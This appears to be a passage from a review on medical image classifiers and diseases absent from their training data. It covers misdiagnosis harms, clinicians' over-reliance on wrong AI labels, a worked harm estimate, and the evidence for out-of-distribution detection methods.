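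*Fulminant Pyoderma Gangrenosum After Outpatient Knee Arthroscopy* (Bates, Sheean and colleagues, 2021) describes how surgeons can keep mistaking pyoderma gangrenosum for an infection. After the operation the wound gets worse, as an uncontrolled infection would, so the surgeons operate again. Each operation may also remove visible signs of the true disease. Laboratory tests and tissue samples don't settle the diagnosis, because their findings are not specific to pyoderma gangrenosum and doctors have to rule out other causes.

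The largest set of figures comes from *Clinical Features of Neutrophilic Dermatosis Variants Resembling Necrotizing Fasciitis* (2019), which covers 54 patients from three hospitals and the published literature. Forty had pyoderma gangrenosum and 14 had a severe form of Sweet syndrome, a related inflammatory disease. Doctors had first diagnosed 51 (94%) with necrotizing fasciitis, an infection that rapidly destroys tissue under the skin. Surgeons debrided 42 patients, one of them 12 times, and performed four amputations. All the patients responded to immunosuppressants. The study included only patients whose disease resembled a necrotizing infection, so 94% is not the general misdiagnosis rate for either disease.

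Individual cases show how much harm the error can do. *Necrotizing neutrophilic dermatosis* (Gowda, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) describes a woman with leukaemia who had a leg amputated for presumed necrotizing fasciitis. Her symptoms continued until doctors recognised and treated her Sweet syndrome. *A Case of Pyoderma Gangrenosum Misdiagnosed as Necrotizing Infection* (Saffie and Shroff, 2018) reports a patient who nearly lost a limb after repeated debridement. *Necrotizing Fasciitis Versus Pyoderma Gangrenosum* (Bisarya, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2011) describes a man who did not improve with antibiotics or subsequent surgery but responded to steroids within 48 hours.

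None of these cases involved a classifier. They show what could happen if a classifier listed wound infections but not pyoderma gangrenosum, and a surgeon believed its label. Some of these operations were probably reasonable at the time, because necrotizing fasciitis can kill quickly and the patient may die while the surgeon waits for certainty. An estimate of the harm from a classifier should count only the operations that would not have happened without its label.

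### A disease that advances without the right treatment

Doctors can miss necrotizing fasciitis because early on it can look like cellulitis, a common skin infection that usually clears with antibiotics alone. *A case of necrotizing fasciitis initially misdiagnosed as cellulitis* (Joshi, Alomar and colleagues, 2024) describes a 17-year-old whom a rural hospital transferred with a diagnosis of cellulitis in his right leg and suspected sepsis. Within four hours, surgeons had cut open the tissue around the muscles to relieve pressure and removed dead tissue. He spent ten days in hospital and needed a skin graft. A single case can't show how much of this an earlier diagnosis would have prevented.

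Antibiotics are part of the correct treatment for necrotizing fasciitis, but they are often not enough without surgery. The harm from a wrong label depends on how fast the disease moves and how soon someone notices that the treatment isn't working. A clinic can limit this harm in some cases by asking patients to come back if they are no better in two weeks. That works for tinea treated as eczema, but would be far too slow for necrotizing fasciitis.

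### Tests that the patient did not need

There is less clinical evidence for needless testing. One example is the reverse of the previous error, when doctors suspect necrotizing fasciitis in a patient who doesn't have it, because the test can be an operation. *Necrotizing fasciitis of the extremities* describes a university hospital where surgeons opened suspicious limbs both to diagnose and to treat the disease, looking for grey, dead tissue and for layers that separated too easily. Of 27 cases initially diagnosed as necrotizing fasciitis, microscopic examination failed to confirm three. The study excluded those three, so it doesn't report what they had or whether the surgery harmed them. A classifier that listed necrotizing fasciitis but not cellulitis could lead to the same operation for patients with cellulitis.

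Skin cancer classifiers create a milder version of the problem. The best algorithms in the 2019 skin contest classified 47.1% of images of diseases missing from their training data as malignant, and a doctor who trusted that label would usually order a biopsy. A biopsy of a harmless scar does little damage to one patient, so the harm matters mainly when many patients have unnecessary biopsies.

### How often clinicians follow a wrong label

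A wrong label does no harm if the clinician rejects it. Researchers have measured how often clinicians reject wrong labels from AI, but mostly for diseases on the classifier's list.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read lung tissue with and without an AI system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of the 120, or 77.5%. But in 81 of those 93 readings, the pathologist's diagnosis had also been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12 it changed from right to wrong.

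These figures support two estimates of the AI's influence. Of the 120 readings with a wrong prediction, 12 (10%) went from right to wrong. Without the AI, the pathologists had been wrong in at least 81 of the 120 and so right in at most 39, which means that at least 31% of their correct diagnoses (12 of 39) were lost. The 10% figure is the right one for estimating harm across all patients with a missing disease, including those whose doctor would have missed it anyway. Even that figure attributes every change to the AI, although pathologists sometimes change their minds between two readings of the same slide. With the AI, pathologists also corrected 477 wrong diagnoses, so it did far more good than harm overall.

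*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with eight pathologists and 115 biopsies of the larynx. AI assistance raised the share of invasive cancers that the pathologists detected from 83% to 89%. However, in 19 assisted readings both the AI and the pathologist missed a cancer, and in five of those the pathologist had found it when working alone. The 19 errors came from six slides, and the software had marked its prediction as low-confidence on all six. Less experienced pathologists followed some badly wrong predictions despite the warning. The software would give no such warning if it labelled an unseen disease with high confidence.

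Larger effects appear in experiments with more frequent errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to choose treatments in written cases of acute respiratory failure based on real patients. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which need antibiotics, diuretics and steroids respectively. On decisions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without its prediction and 50% of the time with it. The rate of giving unnecessary treatments rose from 40% to 55%, and the rate of withholding necessary ones rose from 31% to 41%.

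The most dramatic figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. As the review points out, these percentages don't carry over directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI and chose its errors. They do show that experience protects clinicians only partly.

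Training doesn't remove the risk either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those whose version of ChatGPT contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version had none.

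An experiment with rare blood diseases is closer to the problem of a missing disease. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave 28 physicians five cases each, first without help and then with a list of ten possible diagnoses from a language model. When the list lacked the true disease, the physicians' answers mostly stayed the same or got worse. The odds ratio was 46, but the confidence interval ran from 6 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is almost unknown. The analysis also combined "no better" with "worse", so it cannot distinguish a useless list from a misleading one. Showing the physicians the model's reasoning did not help.

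### Multiplying the factors

An estimate of the yearly harm from one missing disease combines five numbers:

harm per year = cases per year × share with the unseen disease × chance of the wrong label × chance that the clinician acts on it × harm per wrong treatment

Each chance applies only to the patients who remain after the previous step. If the classifier does not abstain, its label is certain to be wrong, so the third factor is the chance that it gives the particular label that leads to the harmful treatment. The fourth factor should include only treatment that the clinician would not have given without the label.

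The share of patients with unseen diseases is sometimes easy to find. Schepke and colleagues kept 240 children in their analysis and left out ten with germ cell tumours, about 4% of the total, because the classifier had no class for those tumours. For a rarer disease, published incidence gives a rough figure. *Cutaneous Pyoderma Gangrenosum of the Hand* (Mihailidis, Izadi and Gujral, 2018) puts the incidence of pyoderma gangrenosum at 3 to 10 cases per million, presumably per year.

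An imaginary skin service covers 10 million people and uses a classifier on 100,000 cases a year. The classifier's list of diseases includes eczema and infected wounds but neither tinea nor pyoderma gangrenosum. About 50 patients a year have pyoderma gangrenosum, at 5 cases per million people, and an assumed 2,000 have tinea.

Comparing a worse rash with an amputation requires a common unit, such as days of full health lost. Losing a tenth of one's health for ten days counts as one day. We assume that steroid cream on tinea reduces the patient's health by 5% for four weeks, a loss of 1.4 days. For pyoderma gangrenosum, we assume that each needless debridement causes a loss of 20 days through a larger wound and slower recovery, and that 7% of these patients lose a limb, as in the series of 54. If an amputation causes a loss of 1,000 days, roughly 15% of a person's health for 18 years, the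 average harm is 20 + 0.07 × 1,000 = 90 days.

| Factor | Tinea labelled as eczema | Pyoderma gangrenosum labelled as an infected wound |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with the unseen disease | 2% | 0.05% |
| Chance of the wrong label | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance that the clinician acts on it | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong treatments per year | 240 | 6 |
| Days of full health lost per wrong treatment | 1.4 | 90 |
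| Days of full health lost per year | 336 | 540 |

Tinea is 40 times as common in this example, but pyoderma gangrenosum does more harm. Both columns use the same two middle chances to keep the comparison simple. The 0.2 is a guess between the 10% in the lung trial and the much larger effects in the mammogram experiment. In reality, a surgeon might question a label more carefully before operating than a family doctor would before prescribing a cream, which would lower the figure for pyoderma gangrenosum.

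The amputation rate is the weakest input, because it comes from patients with unusually severe disease. At half that rate, the harm falls to 55 days per wrong treatment and 330 days a year, about the same as for tinea. A team should vary each input over a plausible range and see whether the order of the diseases changes. If it does, as here, both diseases need protection until better data are available. The team can also use the results in a table of penalties for different errors, such as the one in Google's dermatology study.

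### Rare diseases that cause more harm than common ones

National figures for doctors' errors show the same effect. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, multiplied the yearly number of new cases of each disease by the share of patients who suffer serious harm (death or permanent disability) after a missed or delayed diagnosis. The table shows two pairs from their results, with plausible ranges in brackets.

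| Disease | New US cases per year | Missed or delayed | Serious harms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% | 10,000 (7,000–15,000) |
| Aortic aneurysm and dissection | 96,000 | 35.6% | 21,000 (12,000–31,000) |
| Prostate cancer | 233,000 | 2.4% | 3,000 (2,000–17,000) |
| Spinal abscess | 14,000 | 62.1% | 5,000 (4,000–6,000) |

Heart attacks are 13 times as common as aortic aneurysm and dissection (a bulge or tear in the body's main artery), but errors in diagnosing heart attacks cause about half as much serious harm. Similarly, misdiagnosis of spinal abscess, a pocket of pus near the spinal cord, is estimated to cause more serious harm than misdiagnosis of prostate cancer, although the range for prostate cancer is wide enough that the order could be reversed.

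The difference comes almost entirely from how often doctors miss each disease. Once they miss it, the chance of serious harm is about 50% to 60% for all four. A disease that doctors usually catch, such as a heart attack, could therefore become a major source of harm if it were missing from a classifier's list and clinicians relied on the result.

Newman-Toker and colleagues counted only harm caused by the missed disease. They excluded harm from unnecessary tests, and their definition would also exclude an amputation for an infection the patient never had. A hospital that used their method would therefore underestimate the danger of leaving pyoderma gangrenosum out of a classifier's training data.

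Their inputs are also uncertain. They estimate that doctors miss or delay 11.1% of diagnoses across the three disease categories they studied. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* found a rate of 3.2% among US Medicare patients hospitalized with ten high-risk conditions. It used a narrower definition, which covered possible errors in the nine days before admission, so the rates are not directly comparable. But they show that one factor in the product can easily change threefold. Spinal abscess had one of the higher error rates in both studies, which suggests that the ranking of diseases is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

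### Whether this failure has injured patients

None of these studies documents a patient who was injured because a classifier mislabelled a disease missing from its training data and a clinician acted on the label. The amputations and repeated operations are observed harm, but they followed doctors' own mistakes. The experiments with wrong AI advice measured decisions on written cases, slides and mammograms, and no patient received treatment because of them. Moosa and colleagues found wrong tumour labels on tissue from real patients, but did not report that any patient received cancer treatment because of those labels.

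The lack of documented injuries is weak evidence of safety. To recognise such an injury, someone would have to establish the true disease, know that the classifier had influenced the decision, and check whether the disease was on the classifier's list. A hospital might record the event only as a misdiagnosis. Some cases may also be reported to manufacturers or regulators but never reach a medical journal.

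### The cost of withholding a diagnosis

Abstention can prevent a wrong treatment, but it can also delay treatment. Drexler, Brembach and colleagues (2024), in *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification*, measured the delay in 1,481 patients who had surgery for brain and spinal tumours at a hospital in Hamburg. The Heidelberg classifier gave 69 of the tumours a top score below 0.3, which counts as no match. Doctors took a median of 17 days after surgery to decide on a treatment for these patients, compared with 9 days for patients with scores between 0.3 and 0.84. The study did not report this comparison for clear matches.

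It did include clear matches in a separate analysis of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Patients without a match started further treatment a median of 38.5 days after surgery, compared with 28 days for those with middling scores and 29 days for those with clear matches. Median survival was 12 months for patients without a match, 18 months for those with middling scores and 16 months for those with clear matches.

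Drexler and colleagues describe this as an adverse clinical impact of the failed classification, but the delay probably doesn't explain all of the difference in survival. The unmatched samples contained less tumour tissue, and more of them came from tumours that had returned after radiotherapy. Patients whose tumours have returned often do worse however quickly treatment starts. The unmatched group also included only 22 glioblastomas. The studies that Drexler and colleagues cite suggest that survival may be worse when treatment starts more than eight weeks after surgery, and 38.5 days is well within that limit. It is uncertain whether the extra ten days harmed anyone.

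Most of these patients probably did not have an unseen disease. Glioblastoma was the most common diagnosis among the 69, and the classifier had a class for it. The harm from abstaining therefore falls largely on patients with listed diseases. Drexler and colleagues recommend that doctors who suspect glioblastoma from what they see during surgery and under the microscope start planning treatment early. A hospital can apply the same idea to any classifier by deciding in advance what happens to a patient while the diagnosis is open.

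A withheld answer can also influence the clinician. Jabbour and colleagues gave some participants an AI that hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". Their accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% for those who saw the wrong predictions and 62% without AI, though the difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. Unnecessary treatment returned to its normal level. But clinicians withheld necessary treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI, even though they had confirmed that the message did not indicate whether the disease was present. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may still have read it as a sign that the disease was absent. In an exploratory analysis, the increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had.

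The harm from false alarms belongs in the same calculation as the harm from wrong labels. In the imaginary skin service, patients lose 876 days of full health a year to the two missing diseases. If a detector flags half of those patients and clinicians then treat all of the flagged ones correctly, that saves 438 days. If it also flags 5% of the other patients, about 4,900 people face an unnecessary delay or further test. The detector does more good than harm only if each false alarm takes away less than 0.09 days of full health, or about two hours. With the 9% detection rate from the retinal experiment, the limit would be about 23 minutes.

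## Choosing a method that flags unseen diseases

A detector gives each case a flagging score and withholds the diagnosis when the score passes a threshold. Moving the threshold trades missed diseases against false alarms, but only a better score can reduce both. The scores a team can use depend mostly on its data and models. Some scores require only the trained classifier, while others require several classifiers, images of rare diseases, a large collection of normal tissue or a large pretrained model.

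### With only a trained classifier

The simplest score is 1 minus the largest softmax probability. It needs no extra data or training, and a hospital can compute it even for a commercial product if the product displays its confidence. The score is high mainly when the classifier splits its probability among several listed diseases.

The *energy score* uses the raw scores z₁ to zₙ from before the softmax step:

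energy = −log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

High energy means that no listed disease scored well. In the earlier skin example, raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 gave eczema a softmax share of 0.98, and so did raw scores of −4, −8 and −9. Their energies are −6.0 and 4.0, so energy can flag the second rash, which softmax can't distinguish from the first. A simpler version flags a case when its largest raw score is low. Neither version helps when the unseen disease looks like a listed one. A tinea case with raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 has the same energy as an eczema case with those scores. Listed diseases with few training cases can also cause false alarms, because a network often gives them lower raw scores.

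Other methods ignore the raw scores and measure how far the case's features lie from those of the training cases. The *Mahalanobis distance* to disease k is

distance = √((f − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μₖ))

where f is the list of features for the new case, μₖ is the average for disease k, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The flagging score is the distance to the nearest disease. Suppose there are two unrelated features, and among eczema cases the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1. A case that differs from the average by 10 on both is one standard deviation away on the first feature but ten on the second. Its distance is √(1² + 10²), or about 10, and nearly all of that comes from the second feature.

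This distance can reveal an unusual combination of features that the final layer ignores. But developers have to estimate Σ, which is hard with many features and few cases. If a disease has fewer training cases than features, they can't compute the distance without further assumptions. Developers often pool all the diseases to estimate a single Σ, but the common diseases then dominate the estimate.

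The *nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from the new case to its k-th closest training case. It avoids that estimate and assumes nothing about the shape of each disease's cluster, but imbalance can still make it unreliable for rarer diseases. If k is 50 and a listed disease has only 30 training cases, at least 20 of the 50 nearest cases must have other diseases, so an ordinary patient with the rarer disease can look unfamiliar.

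A third approach measures change in directions where the training cases hardly vary. If two features always rise together in the listed diseases, a case in which only one rises is suspicious. The *residual score* measures such departures, and the ViM method combines it with the energy score. All these methods depend on the classifier's features, so they can't use a visual detail that training discarded.

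### With several classifiers

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same task from different starting points. Developers can average the networks' shares and use the largest average as the confidence, or they can score the disagreement between the networks:

disagreement = entropy of the average shares − average entropy of each network's shares

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread across diseases. If two networks each give a patient a share of 0.5 for eczema and 0.5 for psoriasis, both are uncertain, but their disagreement is 0. If, for a second patient, one network gives eczema a share of 1 and the other gives psoriasis a share of 1, the average shares are again 0.5 each and have the same entropy, but the disagreement is as large as it can be for two diseases. The second patient is more likely to have a condition that the training data was insufficient to identify.

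The networks in an ensemble don't disagree if they all label a tinea patient as eczema at 0.98, yet they may disagree a lot about a listed disease with few training cases, because they had little to learn from. Ensembles also multiply the computation needed. A method called dropout imitates an ensemble with less computation by running one network many times with random parts switched off and averaging the results. Gutbrod and colleagues included dropout in their OpenMIBOOD benchmark, where it had an average AUROC of 0.53 on the harder unfamiliar images, the same as ordinary softmax confidence.

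### With some cases of rare diseases

Hospitals often have a few images of diseases that are too rare to list. Developers can use these images in several ways to teach the classifier what unlisted diseases look like.

*Outlier exposure* adds a training penalty that pushes the shares for the rare cases towards equality, about 0.04 each for a list of 26. The detector still uses softmax confidence, which should now be lower for unlisted diseases. Developers can also put all the rare cases in one extra class, "other", and use its share as the flagging score. This is simple, but the class has to cover diseases that may have only rarity in common. Developers can instead give each rare disease its own class and use the sum of those classes' shares as the score.

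All three approaches depend on how closely the rare training cases resemble the diseases the classifier will encounter later. A poor match probably explains why the extra class failed for the winning team in the 2019 skin contest.

### Google's dermatology study

Roy and colleagues compared these approaches on the Google Health skin data in 2021. Their main contribution to testing was to divide the 199 rare conditions into three groups, so that no rare condition in the test set appeared in training or validation.

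| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of the 26 common conditions | 8,854 | 1,251 | 1,192 |
| Rare conditions | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| Cases of rare conditions | 1,111 | 1,082 | 937 |

Roy and colleagues also kept each patient in only one group, and balanced the groups by medical risk and skin type. The rare conditions used for testing did not appear in training, so the detector had to generalise to diseases it had never seen rather than recognise familiar ones. They note that this may underestimate performance in a clinic, where some patients will have rare conditions from the training set.

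Their new method gives each of the 68 rare training conditions its own class, so the network has 94 classes in all. It then adds two penalties:

total penalty = fine penalty + λ × coarse penalty

The fine penalty is the usual training penalty, based on the share given to the correct condition. The coarse penalty applies the same formula to the total share given to the correct group, common or rare. λ sets the weight of the coarse penalty. Roy and colleagues call this method *hierarchical outlier detection*.

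Suppose a training patient has rare condition A, and the network gives A a share of 0.2, the other 67 rare conditions 0.5 together, and the common conditions 0.3. The fine penalty depends only on A's share and is −log 0.2, or 1.61. The coarse penalty depends on the total rare share and is −log 0.7, or 0.36. If the network moves another 0.2 from the common conditions to other rare ones, the fine penalty stays the same but the coarse penalty drops to 0.11. Training therefore rewards the network for separating rare conditions from common ones, even when it can't identify the specific rare condition. For a new patient, the flagging score is the total share of the 68 rare classes. An unseen condition may not closely match any of these classes, but small shares across many of them can still add up to a high score.

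The table gives the results for methods built on the same pretrained network, averaged over five training runs. The last column is the share of common conditions that the classifier diagnosed correctly.

| Method | Rare cases in training | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Largest softmax share | No | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.729 | 68.2% |
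| One "other" class | Yes | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| 68 rare classes, fine penalty only | Yes | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| 68 rare classes, both penalties (λ = 0.1) | Yes | 0.794 | 74.0% |

Most of the improvement over a single "other" class came from splitting it into 68 classes, and the coarse penalty added about 0.01. A larger λ worsened the results. At λ = 1, the AUROC fell to 0.713 and accuracy on common conditions fell to 50.5%, probably because training put too much weight on separating common from rare conditions and too little on diagnosis.

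Mahalanobis distance came last, which Roy and colleagues attribute to poor estimates of each condition's average and spread. Their network produced 512 features, so describing one condition takes 512 + 512 × 512, or about 263,000 numbers, yet some of the common conditions had only around 80 training cases. Roy and colleagues add that the method does well on most public benchmarks because those have similar numbers of cases in every class. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by balancing the data or reducing the number of features.

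Training on more rare conditions raised the AUROC by smaller and smaller amounts, from 0.731 with 17 conditions to 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68. Roy and colleagues expect further gains from additional conditions because the curve had not flattened completely. A hospital with only a few rare conditions in its training data should expect a result close to that of plain softmax confidence.

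The new method can also lower accuracy on common conditions, though the best result doesn't show this. Roy and colleagues repeated the comparison with four ways of pretraining the network. The new method detected rare conditions better than a single "other" class each time, but accuracy on common conditions fell in three of the four, by 2.3 to 5.3 percentage points. They had chosen the version of each network that detected rare conditions best, and diagnostic accuracy peaked at a different stage of training. A team that uses this method should check both detection and diagnostic accuracy before choosing a version.

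Averaging five networks raised the AUROC from 0.794 to 0.816. The best combination reached 0.830, with 76.3% accuracy on common conditions. It included three networks pretrained on a very large collection of everyday photographs and two pretrained on unlabelled skin images. A search procedure picked these five from 40 candidates using the validation cases. Predictions differed more between networks with different pretraining than between networks that differed only in their random starting point, which may be why the mixture helped.

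The combined system had an AUROC of 0.892 for high-risk rare conditions, 0.814 for medium-risk ones and 0.833 for low-risk ones. The high-risk result is encouraging but comes from only 64 cases. The AUROC for patients with dark brown or black skin was 0.943, but that group had only 18 rare cases and 28 common ones, so the result is very weak evidence of how the system would perform for these patients in general.

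Even the best combination was unreliable. At a threshold that got 95% of one group right, whether common or rare, it got 61.4% of the other group wrong.

### Google's cost matrix

Roy and colleagues also compared the systems using a *cost matrix*, a table that assigns a penalty to each type of error.

| Patient's condition | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Diagnosis withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
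| Common | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rare, unseen | Not possible | 1 | 0 |

Withholding a prediction has a penalty of 0.5 for a common condition because the patient can still seek advice elsewhere. A dermatologist checked these values, but Roy and colleagues call them rough approximations. At every detection rate, the combined system had a lower total penalty than a baseline of five networks with a single "other" class. Its penalty was lowest when it flagged 92% of the unseen cases.

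That optimum depends heavily on the share of patients who have unseen diseases. Suppose the classifier is right for 76% of common cases, and a patient has probability p of an unseen disease. The average penalty is p + 0.24 × (1 − p) for giving a diagnosis and 0.5 × (1 − p) for withholding it. Withholding has the lower penalty when p is above about 0.21. In the test set, 44% of cases had unseen conditions, twice the share in the full data, so frequent flagging did better under the matrix. The same matrix would give a different optimum for a clinic where 2% of patients have unseen diseases.

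The matrix also gives every wrong diagnosis the same penalty, so confusing two harmless rashes is penalized as heavily as labelling pyoderma gangrenosum as an infected wound. Estimates of the harm from confusing each pair of diseases could replace the 1s.

### With mostly normal tissue

*Anomaly detection* trains a model only on normal images and flags images that differ from them. *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025), which compares 23 such methods, recommends the approach where normal images are plentiful and abnormal ones are rare or hard to collect. In a common design, a network compresses and rebuilds each image, and the flagging score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. A network trained only on normal tissue should rebuild a tumour badly.

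The method needs no disease cases, so an imbalance between diseases doesn't affect it. It can miss a lesion that differs only slightly from normal tissue, because the network may rebuild the lesion well. *Normal and Abnormal Pathology Knowledge-Augmented Vision-Language Model for Anomaly Detection* (2025) contrasts pathology with factory inspection, where defects such as scratches and missing parts are usually well defined. Abnormal tissue can involve complicated changes in both the cells and their arrangement. The training images also have to cover every kind of normal tissue. A model trained on adult cerebellum would probably flag healthy infant cerebellum, though that would be a safer error than calling it medulloblastoma.

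A larger limitation is that anomaly detection separates normal cases from abnormal ones, and the diseases in the training data are abnormal too. If a classifier was trained on eczema but not tinea, anomaly detection alone would flag both equally readily. It is most useful for checking cases that the classifier has labeled normal.

*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes a system that labels healthy tissue and known kinds of damage in mouse liver, which drug developers examine for signs of poisoning. The system also flags kinds of tissue it wasn't trained on, using Mahalanobis distance with a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds help with class imbalance because a class whose examples vary widely no longer sets the limit for one whose examples are similar. The system mistook only 0.16% of damaged tissue for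 healthy and 0.35% of healthy tissue for damaged. Those rates measure how well it separates healthy from damaged tissue, which is easier than recognising that a kind of damage is new.

Evidence from human scans is less encouraging. Gutbrod and colleagues describe an earlier public challenge in which teams trained their methods on brain scans of healthy adults and on abdominal scans. Performance varied widely by type of anomaly, and none of the methods was robust enough for immediate clinical use.

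### What current benchmarks show

OpenMIBOOD (2025) is the broadest comparison of flagging scores on medical images. Its 14 datasets fall into three groups: microscope images of tumour cells, brain scans and videos of surgery. The surgical group tests whether the scores flag unfamiliar instruments, so the other two groups matter more for diagnosis.

The table shows AUROCs for some of the scores. In the first two columns, the classifier had learned to recognise dividing cells in one type of tumour. The first column averages over seven sets of images from other tumours, most of which also came from other scanners or laboratories. The second covers the one set from the same scanner and institution as the training images, where the main difference was the type of cell. The last two columns use the classifier described earlier that labels brain scans "Alzheimer's" or "normal". The third column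 covers scans with strokes or brain tumours and scans from a different kind of machine (CT). The fourth covers patients who had one of the two diagnoses but were scanned with a different MRI scanner or setting.

| Score | Other tumours | Other cell type, same scanner | Strokes, brain tumours and CT | Listed diagnoses, other scanner or setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
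| ViM | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Largest softmax share | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Energy score | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

The many-layer version of Mahalanobis distance falls to 0.72 when only the cell type changes, though it otherwise looks clearly better than the alternatives. Gutbrod and colleagues explain that the early layers of a network respond to simple properties such as colour and edges, which differ between scanners. They warn that this method's results are potentially misleading, and *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) repeats the caution. The method also used examples of unfamiliar images to set the weight of each layer, and a hospital won't have such examples for a disease that nobody has seen yet.

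The brain results need the same caution. Most of the feature-based scores reached 0.96 or more on strokes and brain tumours, but they did just as well at flagging scans of listed diagnoses from another scanner or setting. The stroke and tumour scans came from other collections, so the scores may have picked up differences between collections as well as the disease. A hospital that installed such a detector and later bought a new scanner could get many false alarms.

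This may also explain why Mahalanobis distance did better than softmax confidence on OpenMIBOOD but worse in Google's data, where common and rare conditions came from the same clinics. Where the scanner and institution stayed the same in OpenMIBOOD, the advantage over softmax was only 0.04. Differences in class balance may have contributed too, as Roy and colleagues suggest.

Gutbrod and colleagues also gave the 24 methods an advantage by tuning any adjustable settings on different images from the same unfamiliar datasets they later used for testing. Roy and colleagues used separate rare conditions for validation and testing, which is closer to the situation in a clinic. For its harder tests, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) withholds classes from the same dataset that supplies the training images, so differences between datasets can't reveal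 which images are unfamiliar.

The gap between easy and hard tests is especially wide in retinal imaging. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) suggests that retinal photographs may be fairly easy to separate from other images, possibly without deep learning, because clinics take them with dedicated cameras under standard conditions. Flagging unseen retinal diseases is far harder, as the earlier retinal experiment showed.

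### Whether larger pretrained models have closed the gap

Large pretrained models could help because they learn features from far more images than a hospital can label, before anyone chooses the list of diseases. Those features may keep details that a classifier trained only on the listed diseases would discard. In Google's study, pretraining on a much larger photograph collection modestly raised the hierarchical method's AUROC, from 0.770 to 0.794.

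Many newer detectors use *vision-language models*, which learn from images paired with text. The model converts each image and each description into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for matching pairs similar. Developers can then describe each listed disease and flag any image that matches none of the descriptions well, without training a classifier.

Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, report some of the best results so far. Their method, ZIO, uses models pretrained on microscope slides and text. For each listed disease it takes the average of several text descriptions and one example slide, and combines them with equal weight:

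reference for disease k = 0.5 × slide vector + 0.5 × text vector

ZIO rescales the references to the same length, compares a new slide with all of them, and flags the slide if even the best match is poor. It needs only one slide per disease, so imbalance between common and rare listed diseases affects it much less than it affects Mahalanobis distance.

In one test, the listed diseases were the two most common types of lung cancer. ZIO had an AUROC of 0.87 on rare lung cancers, compared with 0.80 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.69 for an outlier-exposure method that had used kidney tumours as its examples of unlisted disease. But the listed and rare cancers came from different collections, so part of the 0.87 may reflect differences in how laboratories prepared or scanned the slides. The rare-cancer collection also included the two common types, so a comparison within it would have separated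 the effect of the disease from the effect of slide preparation and scanning.

The competing methods may also have been at a disadvantage. They used the same pretrained features as ZIO, but Kahya and colleagues ran those features through an additional image network because many of the methods require one. Kahya and colleagues acknowledge that pathology researchers usually add a much simpler final layer.

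A second test avoided the problem of different collections by taking all its slides from one brain tumour archive. The archive had 125 tumour types, of which seven were listed and 118 were not. ZIO had an AUROC of 0.93. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the listed tumours, it missed 28% of the unlisted ones, compared with 91% in the retinal experiment at the same false-alarm rate. Using ten example slides per disease instead of one raised the AUROC only to 0.94. A version that examined small patches of each slide, without the wider tissue context, had an AUROC of 0.75.

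This is strong evidence that a pretrained model can detect many unlisted tumours, but it doesn't show that the model can detect the hardest ones. A neuropathologist helped group the tumours so that the groups looked different under the microscope, which makes the average case easier than telling closely related tumours apart. Kahya and colleagues did not run competing detectors in this test. The model's pretraining data may also have included slides or descriptions of some of the "unlisted" tumours, an advantage it couldn't have with a disease that emerged after its training.

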